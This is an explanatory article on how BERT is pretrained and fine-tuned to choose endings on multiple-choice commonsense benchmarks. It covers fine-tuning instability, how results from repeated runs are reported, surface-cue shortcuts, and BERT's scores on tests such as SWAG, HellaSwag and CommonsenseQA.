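# BERT fine-tuned on multiple-choice commonsense tests: what the results show about learned knowledge

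## What are BERT and the multiple-choice tests of common sense?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model, a program that learns to predict words by training on large amounts of text. Google released it in the autumn of 2018 as a general starting point for many tasks. Its developers first trained it on unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. Other people could then fine-tune it, which means training all of its parameters further on labelled examples of one task. One such task was to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. BERT did this almost as well as people, and researchers have since disagreed about whether it had learned something about everyday life or only something about the test.

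### The transformer encoder

BERT is based on the transformer, a neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original transformer has an encoder, which turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which uses those vectors to produce text one symbol at a time. BERT has only the encoder, so it outputs one vector for each piece of the input rather than composing text as a chatbot does. A small extra layer turns those vectors into an answer.

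The computation starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. "Playing", for example, becomes "play" and "ing". Each token gets a starting vector, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to. A stack of layers then revises these vectors through self-attention. From each token's vector, a layer computes three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. With Q, K and V standing for the queries, keys and values of the whole text, and d_k for the length of a key, the formula is:

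Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, then passes each token's result through a small network. The next layer repeats the process on the output.

An encoder is "bidirectional", meaning that every token can draw on all the others, to its left and to its right. In a decoder, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because the network gives later ones a weight of zero. GPT, which OpenAI had released a few months before BERT, is a left-to-right model of this kind. Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, illustrate the difference with the sentence "I accessed the bank account". A left-to-right model represents "bank" using "I accessed the" as context, while BERT can also use "account", which rules out a riverbank.

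In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019) measured how much bidirectionality matters. They pretrained a left-to-right model and a bidirectional one of the same size on the same text, then fine-tuned both on five language tasks. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the left-to-right model scored 77.8 and the bidirectional one 87.9 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. On judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the left-to-right model scored 77.5% and the bidirectional one 86.5%. The gap was under two points on judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. None of the five tasks tested common sense, so the experiment doesn't show how much of BERT's success on such tests comes from bidirectionality.

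### Two pretraining tasks

A left-to-right model learns by predicting each word from the words before it. This method fails for a bidirectional network with several layers, because information about the word to be predicted would reach its position through the neighbouring words and make the prediction trivial.

BERT's developers got round this with masked language modelling, which works like a fill-in-the-gap exercise. Their program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network predicts the original tokens. Of the chosen tokens, the program replaces 80% with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. If "hairy" is the chosen word in "my dog is hairy", the network usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", but occasionally receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence.

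The developers used this mixture because the mask symbol never occurs in fine-tuning and they did not want the network to depend on it. Since any word might be a random substitute, the network also has to keep a useful representation of every token. The exact proportions mattered little. After fine-tuning, the network scored 84.3% on a test of logical inference when pre-training had always used the mask, and 84.2% with the 80/10/10 mixture.

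Masked language modelling rewards learning any regularity that helps to fill the gap. In one example from Devlin and colleagues, a man goes to a store and buys "a gallon of milk", with "of" hidden, and a grasp of English phrasing is enough to restore it. Ranking "hairy" above "apple" after "my dog is" is easier with some knowledge of dogs, or at least of the words that people use near "dog". The task does not separate knowledge of dogs from knowledge of those words, and much of the later dispute about BERT concerns this distinction.

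The second task is next sentence prediction, in which the network receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the corpus. In half of the training pairs it did, and in the other half the second is a random stretch from the corpus. For example, "The man went to the store" forms a true pair with a sentence about him buying milk and a false pair with a sentence about penguins being flightless birds. The network makes this prediction from the final vector of a special token at the start of every input. The same vector is later used to score answer choices.

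Next sentence prediction is much easier than choosing the ending of a story, so it is less useful as practice than it may seem. Its false pairs contain a random passage, usually about a different subject, so most can be identified by the change of topic. BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy. In a commonsense test, the wrong answers are generally on the same topic as the question.

The developers pretrained BERT on BooksCorpus, a collection of books with 800 million words, and on the running text of English Wikipedia, with 2.5 billion words, leaving out lists, tables and headers. They trained two sizes of the model. BERT-Base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the same size as GPT. BERT-Large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Each took four days to pretrain. Both are small by current standards. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking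 the Benchmarks*, ran commonsense tests on open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters.

### What researchers mean by common sense

Common sense has no agreed definition. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, describes it on the web page for its *Machine Common Sense* programme as a basic ability, shared by nearly everyone, to perceive, understand and judge things. Gevers and Daelemans treat it as broad background knowledge about objects, events, social relations, goals, emotions and likely consequences, rather than a single skill with clear limits.

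Do, Li and colleagues (2024) collected older, more specific descriptions in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*. Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand, meant statements so obvious that people would be confused or insulted to hear them. One of his examples is that you have to be awake to eat. Hugo Liu and Push Singh, who built a similar resource called ConceptNet, noted that people typically leave such knowledge out of what they write. BERT was pretrained entirely on written text, so if people seldom write down the obvious, the model has to infer it from what they do write.

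Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued that commonsense reasoning nearly always leads to conclusions that are reasonable but not certain. A woman who sits down at a piano will probably play it, though she might be there to tune it. In many of the tests, the correct answer is therefore the most plausible one, and the others may still be possible.

Test builders have mostly not defined what they are testing. Do and colleagues found that recent dataset papers describe common sense in anything from a sentence to a paragraph and list no defining features. They also had specialists label a sample of questions from CommonsenseQA, a widely used multiple-choice test. About 27% of the questions (give or take nine points) required knowledge that people look up or learn at school. The share was 56% in the successor dataset, CommonsenseQA 2.0, where one question is whether male seahorses can give birth.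 The language models they tested scored four to seven points lower on the questions that did require common sense. An overall score on such a test can therefore overstate the common sense of a model that is good at recalling facts.

### Why the tests are multiple choice

*A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense* (Santos, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why multiple choice became the standard format: early organised efforts used it and others followed, computers can mark the answers, and funders, including DARPA, favoured it. DARPA's programme relied mainly on multiple-choice questions to track its teams' progress on adult common sense.

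Multiple-choice scores can also be compared with a chance level and a human baseline. The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* describes an early test with 1,000 questions about causes and effects, each with two options. The position of the right answer is random, so guessing yields 50%. With four options, it yields 25%. Researchers obtain the human baseline by giving people the same questions.

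A well-known item comes from SWAG, a set of 113,000 questions that Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, built from video captions. A woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. The next sentence begins with "She", and the four possible endings are, in slightly altered wording:

- a) sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll
- b) smiles with someone while the music plays
- c) is in the crowd and watches the dancers
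- d) nervously puts her fingers on the keys

The right answer is d. The part before the choices is called the context, and the three wrong endings are called distractors. The distractors mention a bench, music and a crowd, which all fit the general scene. To reject them, a person uses knowledge that the item doesn't state about what usually happens when somebody sits down at a piano in front of an audience.

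A program may be able to choose the right answer by relying on surface cues, which are features of wording or style that predict the answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. In SWAG, the right ending is normally the real next caption of the video, while the wrong endings come from a language model. If the machine-written endings tended to be longer or to favour certain words, a program could learn to spot them and ignore the situation described. Zellers and colleagues call such cues "annotation artifacts" and give an example from SNLI, an older dataset of sentence pairs. A simple classifier that registers only which words and short phrases occur scored 67.0% on SNLI, against a baseline of 34.3%. They designed SWAG to be free of the cues they knew about, and the same classifier scored only 29.0% on it.

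Zellers and colleagues chose multiple choice over the format of an earlier dataset, which asked for a rating of how likely a statement was. They expected a choice among endings to leave less doubt about the correct label and to allow a direct comparison of machines with people. Their human figure of 88% is the accuracy of the majority vote of five crowd workers on 100 questions. One worker alone scored 82.8%, and the paper's first author, who answered as the expert, scored 85.0%. With so few questions, sampling error alone could shift any of these figures by six points or more, so a gap of a point or two between a model and "human performance" means very little.

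The format also doesn't guarantee that the official answer is the best one. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta (2024) reports that for more than 20% of a sample of questions, people rated a different option as more plausible than the official answer. Many of these questions were ambiguous or had options that did not fit the question. The tests are still widely used. Gevers and Daelemans compared 23 models on four of them and found that the scores consistently predicted success on only a few other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as reasoning about a person's false beliefs.

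In 2018 BERT-Large scored 86.3% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. A year later, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar test, which also gives a short everyday scene and four possible endings. People score 95.6% on it, but BERT-Large scored 47.3%, even after fine-tuning on its training questions.

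## How is BERT fine-tuned to choose among endings?

Neither of BERT's two pretraining tasks involves picking one ending out of four. For SWAG, Devlin and colleagues added a single vector of new parameters to score each ending, then trained the whole network to give the right ending the highest score.

### From text to a score

Take the item about the woman at the piano. A program copies the context four times and joins a different ending to each copy, in this format:

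[CLS] context [SEP] ending [SEP]

[CLS] is the special token that opens the input, and [SEP] marks the end of a segment. The layout is the same as in next sentence prediction, except that a candidate ending replaces the second text.

BERT processes the four sequences separately, using the same parameters each time. The vector for "keys" can include information from "piano" in the same sequence, but not from the other sequences. From each sequence i, the program keeps only the final vector at [CLS], written C_i, which has 768 numbers in BERT-Base and 1,024 in BERT-Large. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a text before fine-tuning, because it was trained only for next sentence prediction.

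The score of an ending is the dot product of C_i with the new vector v, which means multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results:

s_i = v · C_i

The vector v starts with random values, because pretraining has nothing to offer for it. In BERT-Large it makes up about 0.0003% of the parameters. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

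Suppose the four endings of some question get the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. The calculation runs as follows:

| Ending | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.638 |
| Second | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.235 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.095 |
| Fourth | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.032 |
| Sum | | 11.580 | 1.000 |

Training usually measures the error in these probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right ending. If the first ending is right, the loss is −ln(0.638) = 0.449. If the second is right, the loss is 1.449, slightly worse than the 1.386 that results from assigning 25% to each of the four endings.

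The training algorithm then calculates how fast the loss would change with each score. This rate is the ending's probability if the ending is wrong, and the probability minus one if it is right. If the first ending is right, the rates are −0.362, 0.235, 0.095 and 0.032. An update therefore pushes the first score up and the others down, and it pushes hardest on the wrong ending with the highest probability. The algorithm carries these rates back through v and all the layers beneath it to work out how to adjust their parameters, so a question about a piano changes the same parameters that BERT uses for every other text.

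The probabilities are a poor guide to how plausible each ending is. In one HellaSwag item, a man takes out a bench stone and explains how to sharpen a knife, and BERT-Large gave a probability of 100.0% to an ending in which he uses the knife to smooth the stone. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the scores of right and wrong endings widens, so training drives the probabilities towards one and zero. Li, Chen and Van Durme observed this in *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility* (2019) and tried a margin loss instead, which stops widening the gap once the right answer leads by a set amount. BERT-Base's accuracy on COPA, the test of causes and effects, rose from 73.4% to 75.4%, but that is a gain of ten questions out of 500 and may be luck.

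### What follows from scoring each ending separately

BERT scores each ending separately, and only then does the softmax compare the scores. The order of the endings therefore has no effect on the probability each one receives. However, BERT cannot judge an option such as "none of the above", which depends on what the other options contain.

Some ordinary questions also call for a comparison. One *CommonsenseQA* question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Both "child's room" and "own home" are true, but the official answer is "child's room" because it is more specific. BERT scores each option separately, so its score for "own home" can't reflect the fact that a more specific option exists. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) found that BERT-Large got only 35.4% of such questions right in a sample from their development set. They did not test whether separate scoring was the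 reason, and the model could in principle learn to prefer specific answers in general.

A more serious consequence is that the model can learn to rely on surface cues. The formula does not require the score to depend on the context, so the network can lower its loss by raising the score of any ending that contains a phrase more common in right endings. If such a phrase adds 1.5 to the score of the second ending in the example above, that score becomes 2.5 and the ending's probability becomes 0.579, while the first ending's probability drops to 0.351. The model now picks the second ending, even though the context has not changed.

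Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, describe this problem in a two-choice test of arguments, where BERT also scores each candidate separately. They write that using the same parameters for both candidates gives some protection against surface cues, but a cue can still raise the score of either one. The problem arises because the dataset contains these cues and training reinforces their use, not because the candidates are scored separately. A network that processed all the options together could exploit the same cues.

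In *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) drop v and go back to masked language modelling to score endings. They join the context and ending into running text, such as "The man broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot". They then hide the words of the context one at a time and add up the log-probabilities that the network gives to the hidden words. An ending scores higher if it makes the context easier to restore. Because the hidden words are the same for every ending, an ending gets less of an automatic advantage from containing a common word or a fluent phrase.

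### Settings and input formats

For SWAG, Devlin and colleagues trained for 3 epochs (passes through the training questions) with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 2e-5, or 0.00002. The batch size is the number of questions used for each update, and the learning rate controls how far an update moves the parameters. The rate is a fifth of their pretraining rate, so fine-tuning adjusts the existing parameters in small steps. They recommend a narrow range of settings for other tasks too: 2 to 4 epochs, batches of 16 or 32, and learning rates between 2e-5 and 5e-5. Results on datasets with more than 100,000 examples were much less sensitive to these choices than results on small ones. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. Reproducing any fine-tuning result in their paper takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, or a few hours on an ordinary graphics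 card.

Other tests need only small changes to the input. CommonsenseQA has no scene to continue, so the question replaces the context, and its five possible answers make five sequences instead of four. Talmor and colleagues kept the SWAG settings. In the argument test, Niven and Kao put a claim and a reason in the first segment and a candidate assumption in the second.

COPA is less straightforward, because half of its questions ask for an effect and half ask for a cause. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) describes putting the cause first for both kinds of question, so the context comes before a candidate effect but after a candidate cause. For example, the candidate "He dropped a hammer on his foot" goes before the context "The man broke his toe". BERT can then treat the pair as a sentence and its continuation, as it did in next sentence prediction.

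The match with next sentence prediction may not fully explain why this helps. Tamborrino and colleagues also put the cause first when they tested RoBERTa, a later version of BERT pretrained without next sentence prediction, on COPA, and they still got better results than with the original order. They attribute the improvement to the reordering turning two tasks into one, which could matter a good deal with only 400 training questions.

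### Training all of BERT or only a layer on top

Researchers can also freeze BERT, which means leaving its parameters unchanged and training only a new network that takes its output. Zellers and colleagues tried this on HellaSwag with BERT-Base. They fed its output vectors into an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, and trained the LSTM to score the endings. Accuracy on the test questions was 36.2%, compared with 40.5% for BERT-Base with full fine-tuning.

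The same LSTM scored 31.7% with GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. Frozen BERT vectors therefore added 4.5 points, and fine-tuning added another 4.3. With 10,000 test questions, sampling error is only about half a point, so neither gap is likely to come from the choice of questions. However, fine-tuning is not the only difference between the two BERT versions, since the frozen one has a large network without pretraining on top and the fine-tuned one has almost nothing. Zellers and colleagues also report only one figure per model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

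Fine-tuning matters much less on some other tasks. When Devlin and colleagues froze BERT-Base and trained a similar network to find names of people and places in news text, it came within 0.3 points of the fine-tuned model. Choosing endings on HellaSwag apparently requires something that the frozen vectors do not contain in a usable form. It is unclear from the 4.3-point gain whether fine-tuning helps BERT use knowledge about everyday events better or makes it familiar with how the dataset's wrong endings are written.

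### Why training sometimes fails

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data, with the same settings, can produce one good model and one useless one. The runs differ only in their random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed determines the starting values of v and the order of the training questions. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT-Large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted training several times and kept the model that did best on the development set, which contains questions held back from training to compare models.

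Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT-Large 20 times on 1,210 training examples. Five runs failed, with accuracy close to the 50% chance level. The failed models also did poorly on the training examples, so the problem was not memorisation. Zellers and colleagues had trouble even with HellaSwag's 70,000 questions. While they were building the dataset, BERT-Large sometimes stayed at around 25% accuracy. The SWAG settings had become unreliable, so they raised the batch size from 16 to 64 and doubled the warm-up, when the learning rate gradually rises, from 10% to 20% of training. On the finished dataset, they got their best results with 10 epochs instead of 3.

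Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured the effect of the seed by fine-tuning BERT-Large 2,100 times on four language tasks, none of them a commonsense test. For each of three small datasets, they combined 25 sets of starting values for the new layer with 25 orders of the training data. For a larger dataset, they used 15 of each. The starting values and the data order affected the results about equally, although the new layer held only 0.0006% of the parameters. Some sets of starting values did well on all four tasks. Bad runs could often be identified early, so they recommended starting many runs, stopping the weak ones after 20% to 30% of the training and finishing the rest.

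This work established how large the problem was but not what caused it. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) tested and rejected two popular explanations, that fine-tuning wipes out what the model learned in pretraining and that the datasets are too small. Failed models had become worse at predicting hidden words, but the damage was mostly in the top 10 or so of the 24 layers. They had also failed to learn the new task, so new learning could hardly have displaced the old. To test the effect of dataset size, Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and found many more failures with the usual 3 epochs. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full dataset would have received, the failures almost disappeared. Accuracy was still lower than with all the data, so a small dataset limits accuracy but does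 not by itself make training collapse.

What they found in the failed runs was vanishing gradients: the corrections that should reach the lower layers shrank almost to nothing, and most of the network stopped learning. Much of the blame falls on a detail of Adam, the algorithm that applies the updates. Adam keeps running averages of past corrections and of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the standard algorithm compensates by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

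√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

This factor is about 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.80 at the thousandth. BERT's developers left it out, so early updates were up to six and a half times as large as in standard Adam, while v was still random.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020). They trained BERT-Large 50 times on RTE, a set of about 2,500 sentence pairs that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from the other. Without the correction, 48% of the runs ended below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. Training on a small dataset typically takes fewer than 1,000 updates, so the error affects all of them, whereas on a large dataset it fades before most of the updates.

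Mosbach and colleagues propose restoring the correction, keeping the learning rate at 2e-5 and training for 20 epochs. On RTE this raised the mean of 25 runs from 50.9% to 67.3%. The best run improved much less, from 67.5% to 71.1%, because the changes mainly prevented failed runs. Models that fitted the training data equally well still differed on new questions. Zhang and colleagues also got better results by resetting BERT's top few layers to random values before fine-tuning, which suggests that those layers are too specialised for the pretraining tasks.

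There is less evidence on the commonsense tests themselves. Tamborrino and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on COPA with 20 seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.8 points with a new scoring layer and 1.35 points with their score based on hidden words. They attribute the smaller variation to the absence of random new parameters, though they had also changed the loss and the input format. On CommonsenseQA, which has almost 10,000 training questions, *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) reports little variation over five runs.

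### Best run, mean and median

Instability makes it important to know which run a published score comes from. Niven and Kao give unusually complete figures for their 20 runs:

| Summary of the runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best run | 77.0% |
| Median | 71.2% |
| Mean of all 20 | 67.1% |
| Mean without the 5 failed runs | 71.6% |

The best earlier system on this test averaged 71.1%. BERT-Large is well ahead of it by its best run, level with it by its median and four points behind by its mean. The same choice decides whether BERT looks close to people. Those without training in the task averaged 79.8%, about three points above BERT's best run and almost thirteen above its mean. (Niven and Kao went on to show that surface cues accounted for even the best run.)

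The mean score across runs is what to expect from training once, failures included. The median describes a typical run and hardly changes if the failed runs get worse. The best score shows what someone can achieve by training many models and identifying a good one, but it rises with the number of runs. Dodge and colleagues reached 77.3% on RTE with the best of 625 runs, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. Part of that gain is luck, because they chose the best run on the same 277 examples they used to report its score. Zhang and colleagues simulated this choice with separate test questions and found that accuracy starts to fall when the best run is chosen from too many, and they recommend choosing from 5 or 10.

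Papers on commonsense tests differ in how they report results from repeated fine-tuning runs. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* gives its COPA results as means of three runs. Talmor and colleagues plotted the best of three runs when they estimated how BERT-Large would improve with more training data. A difference of a few points between two papers can therefore come from reporting the mean in one and the best run in the other.

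## How accurate is fine-tuned BERT on each benchmark?

BERT-Large's accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests of common sense ranges from 47.3% to 86.3%. For each test, researchers fine-tuned the model on that test's training questions and scored it on questions held back from training.

| Benchmark | Year | Choices | Source of the distractors | Chance | BERT-Large | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
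| SWAG | 2018 | 4 | Language model, filtered with weaker models than BERT | 25% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| COPA | 2011 | 2 | Experts | 50% | 76.5% | 100% |
| Abductive NLI | 2019 | 2 | Crowd workers, filtered with BERT | 50% | 68.6% | 91.4% |
| CODAH | 2019 | 4 | People trying to fool BERT | 25% | 67.5% (69.5% if trained on SWAG first) | 95.3% |
| Cosmos QA | 2019 | 4 | Crowd workers, plus "None of the above" | 25% | 67.1% | 94.0% |
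| PIQA | 2019 | 2 | Crowd workers, filtered with BERT | 50% | 66.8% | 94.9% |
| Social IQa | 2019 | 3 | Crowd workers, partly from right answers to other questions | 33.3% | 64.5% | 84.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | 5 | ConceptNet and crowd workers | 20% | 55.9% | 88.9% |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 4 | Language model, filtered with BERT | 25% | 47.3% | 95.6% |

The tests cover different parts of everyday life. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) covers people's motives, feelings and next steps. In one question, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the choices are that Alex will want to taste it, mop it up or run around in it. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) covers handling objects. In one question, the goal is to find something lost on the carpet, and the choices are to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with a hair net or with a solid seal.

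*Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) pairs passages from personal blogs with questions that people wrote about causes and consequences the blogger left unstated. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced Abductive NLI (natural language inference), which gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. *CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) uses the same format as SWAG, but people wrote its questions while a BERT model tried to answer them.

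### The scores on one scale

Raw accuracies are hard to compare, because guessing earns 50% on PIQA and only 20% on CommonsenseQA. The human scores differ too. A common scale corrects for both by measuring how far BERT gets from chance level to the human score:

(accuracy − chance) / (human − chance)

A model that guesses gets 0 and a model that matches people gets 1.

| Benchmark | Calculation | Result |
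|---|---|---|
| SWAG | (86.3 − 25) / (88.0 − 25) = 61.3 / 63.0 | 0.97 |
| Social IQa | (64.5 − 33.3) / (84.4 − 33.3) = 31.2 / 51.1 | 0.61 |
| Cosmos QA | (67.1 − 25) / (94.0 − 25) = 42.1 / 69.0 | 0.61 |
| CODAH | (67.5 − 25) / (95.3 − 25) = 42.5 / 70.3 | 0.60 |
| COPA | (76.5 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 26.5 / 50.0 | 0.53 |
| CommonsenseQA | (55.9 − 20) / (88.9 − 20) = 35.9 / 68.9 | 0.52 |
| Abductive NLI | (68.6 − 50) / (91.4 − 50) = 18.6 / 41.4 | 0.45 |
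| PIQA | (66.8 − 50) / (94.9 − 50) = 16.8 / 44.9 | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag | (47.3 − 25) / (95.6 − 25) = 22.3 / 70.6 | 0.32 |

The benchmarks rank quite differently on the common scale than they do by raw accuracy. BERT's accuracy is eleven points higher on PIQA than on CommonsenseQA, but on PIQA it covers less of the distance to the human score. Its raw accuracies on Social IQa, PIQA, Cosmos QA, CODAH and abductive NLI are within about four points of each other, but on the common scale they range from 0.37 to 0.61. BERT comes close to 1 only on SWAG.

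### How reliable the human figures are

This scale depends on the human score, which for SWAG, CommonsenseQA and COPA comes from only 100 questions each. Sampling error alone could move the SWAG and CommonsenseQA human scores by about six points either way, which would put BERT anywhere from 0.88 to 1.08 on this scale for SWAG and from 0.48 to 0.57 for CommonsenseQA. On COPA, the crowd workers got all 100 questions right, which is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 97%. Those questions also came from the training set, while BERT's score is for the test set. The human scores for the other benchmarks come from more questions: 200 for Cosmos QA, 707 for CODAH and 900 for Social IQa.

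The researchers also measured human accuracy in different ways. Most took a majority vote of three or five people, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but the CODAH figure is the average accuracy of three individuals. The choice matters most for SWAG, where one crowd worker scored 82.8%. BERT reaches 1.06 when measured against that worker, so whether it beat people on SWAG depends on which people it is compared with and how many. For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues used only annotators who had scored at least 90% on a qualification task, while Talmor and colleagues used no qualification test for CommonsenseQA.

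Human scores are high partly because the benchmark builders removed questions that people got wrong or disagreed on. Huang and colleagues, for instance, kept a question only if at least two of three workers chose the intended answer. This is a sensible way to remove bad questions, but the human score then covers only the questions that were kept. Several builders also removed questions that were easy for a model, which lowers model scores and widens the gap between them and human scores.

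BERT's scores are uncertain too, especially on COPA, which has 500 training questions. The 76.5% COPA score is a mean of three runs. Sap and colleagues got a mean of 75.0% and a best run of 80.8%, and *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* lists an earlier result of 70.5%. On the common scale, these scores run from 0.41 to 0.62, which covers most of the range between PIQA and Social IQa. Small differences in the middle of the table therefore mean little, but the gap between SWAG and HellaSwag is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

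### CommonsenseQA: questions from a knowledge graph

CommonsenseQA best shows what makes a test hard for BERT, because Talmor and colleagues varied both the distractors and the training questions. They started from ConceptNet, which stores everyday knowledge as triples of two concepts and a relation, such as "gambler", "capable of", "lose money". They discarded very general relations, long or non-English phrases, and pairs of concepts with nearly the same spelling, which left 236,208 triples.

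They then looked for three triples with the same first concept and relation. "River", for example, has "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" as related locations. A crowd worker saw all four concepts and wrote three questions about a river, one for each location, with that location as the only right answer. One of these asks where you could stand to see water falling without getting wet, and the answer is "bridge". The worker then added two more distractors to each question, one from ConceptNet with the same relation and one they made up. Workers had instructions to avoid words closely tied to the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door".

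The procedure produced 12,247 questions. Nearly half came from the location relation, although workers did not see the relation and often asked about something else. Ten of the 122 workers wrote more than 85% of the questions, so the dataset's authorship is less varied than one might expect from its size.

The method is meant to keep models from answering by simple association. "Waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" all go with "river", so a model has to use the rest of the question to choose between them. Talmor and colleagues tested this by replacing the hard distractors with random concepts from ConceptNet. BERT-Large's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. That is higher than the human score of 88.9%, but people answered the version with hard distractors.

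The 92.3% score overstates BERT's common sense, because random distractors are mostly off the subject and a model can reject them by learning which words tend to occur together. With these distractors, a far simpler model, which averages the word vectors of the question and of each answer and learns only how to compare the two averages, rose from 31.5% to 74.8%. BERT had also already been trained on a similar task, next sentence prediction.

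#### When the same concepts recur

Talmor and colleagues split the questions into training and test sets in two ways. In the random split, a concept such as "river" can appear in both sets. In the other split, all the questions about a concept go in the same set. BERT-Large scored 55.9% on the random split and 63.6% on the other, although one would expect familiar concepts to help.

The likely reason is that the questions come in threes. Suppose the training set contains the river question whose answer is "waterfall", and the test set contains the one whose answer is "bridge". A model that has learned to connect "river" with "waterfall" then picks "waterfall" on the test question, where it is a distractor. Talmor and colleagues did not test this hypothesis directly, but every trained model they report did worse on the random split, by about five points on average. With over 1,200 test questions,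 BERT's loss of 7.7 points is too large to attribute to sampling error.

This suggests that fine-tuning taught BERT some associations between particular concepts and particular answers, and that these lowered its accuracy when the question changed. Scores on the common scale also need to be read with caution, because they depend on the split. On the easier split, BERT would get (63.6 − 20) / (88.9 − 20) = 0.63 instead of 0.52, even though people wrote the questions and distractors in the same way. The random split became the main version of the test because it was harder.

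#### Which questions BERT gets wrong

To find out where BERT-Large failed, Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 development questions into types:

| Type of question | Share of the sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A surface clue points to the answer | 35% | 77.7% |
| Negation or opposites | 7% | 42.8% |
| Factual knowledge | 13% | 38.4% |
| The answer must be specific enough | 31% | 35.4% |
| Two conditions must hold | 23% | 23.8% |

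(The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can belong to several types.)

One question with a surface clue asks how a car might get off a freeway, and the answer is "exit ramp". "Get off" and "exit" are close in meaning, so a model can find the answer with little knowledge of roads. A question with two conditions asks what you can use to store a book while travelling. The answer is "suitcase", and one distractor is "Library of Congress", which stores books but can't be used while travelling.

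An accuracy of 23.8% is barely better than the 20% expected from guessing among five choices. BERT scores each option separately, which may explain some of its trouble with specific answers, but not its failures on questions that set two conditions. One can judge whether a suitcase holds books and comes along on a trip without seeing the other options. A model that relies on association would fail here because "Library of Congress" is more strongly linked to "book" than "suitcase" is.

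The sample is small, though. Only seven questions involved negation or opposites, so 42.8% means three right answers, and 23.8% means about five. The difference between the top and bottom rows is large enough to take seriously, but the differences among the three rows between them are too small to rank them.

#### Would more training questions help?

Talmor and colleagues also trained BERT-Large on smaller portions of the data and extrapolated from the results. They projected an accuracy of about 75%, or 0.80 on the common scale, with 100,000 examples, roughly ten times as many as they had. A projection that far beyond the data is a rough guess, and it assumes that the new questions would resemble the old ones.

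The outlook was worse on other tests. On Social IQa, BERT-Large's accuracy began to level off at around 20,000 training questions, and Sap and colleagues estimated that it would need nearly a million to exceed 80%. On abductive NLI, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000. A few thousand questions should have been enough if BERT lacked only practice with the format.

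### CODAH: questions written to fool a model

Chen and colleagues let people test their questions against a model while writing them. Most of the writers were computer science students who knew how such models work. A writer entered a short scene and four endings, and a BERT-Base model fine-tuned on SWAG's training questions immediately chose one. The writer could then see what the model got wrong and look for similar weaknesses.

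Students earned extra course credit for a valid question that fooled this model, and the same amount again if it also fooled a model fine-tuned on other students' questions. The second reward was meant to discourage tricks that work only once. For example, if everyone made the right ending the longest, a model would learn the pattern in training and the students would miss the second reward. The dataset also includes questions that did not fool the model. Chen and colleagues checked 4,149 submissions by hand and kept 2,801.

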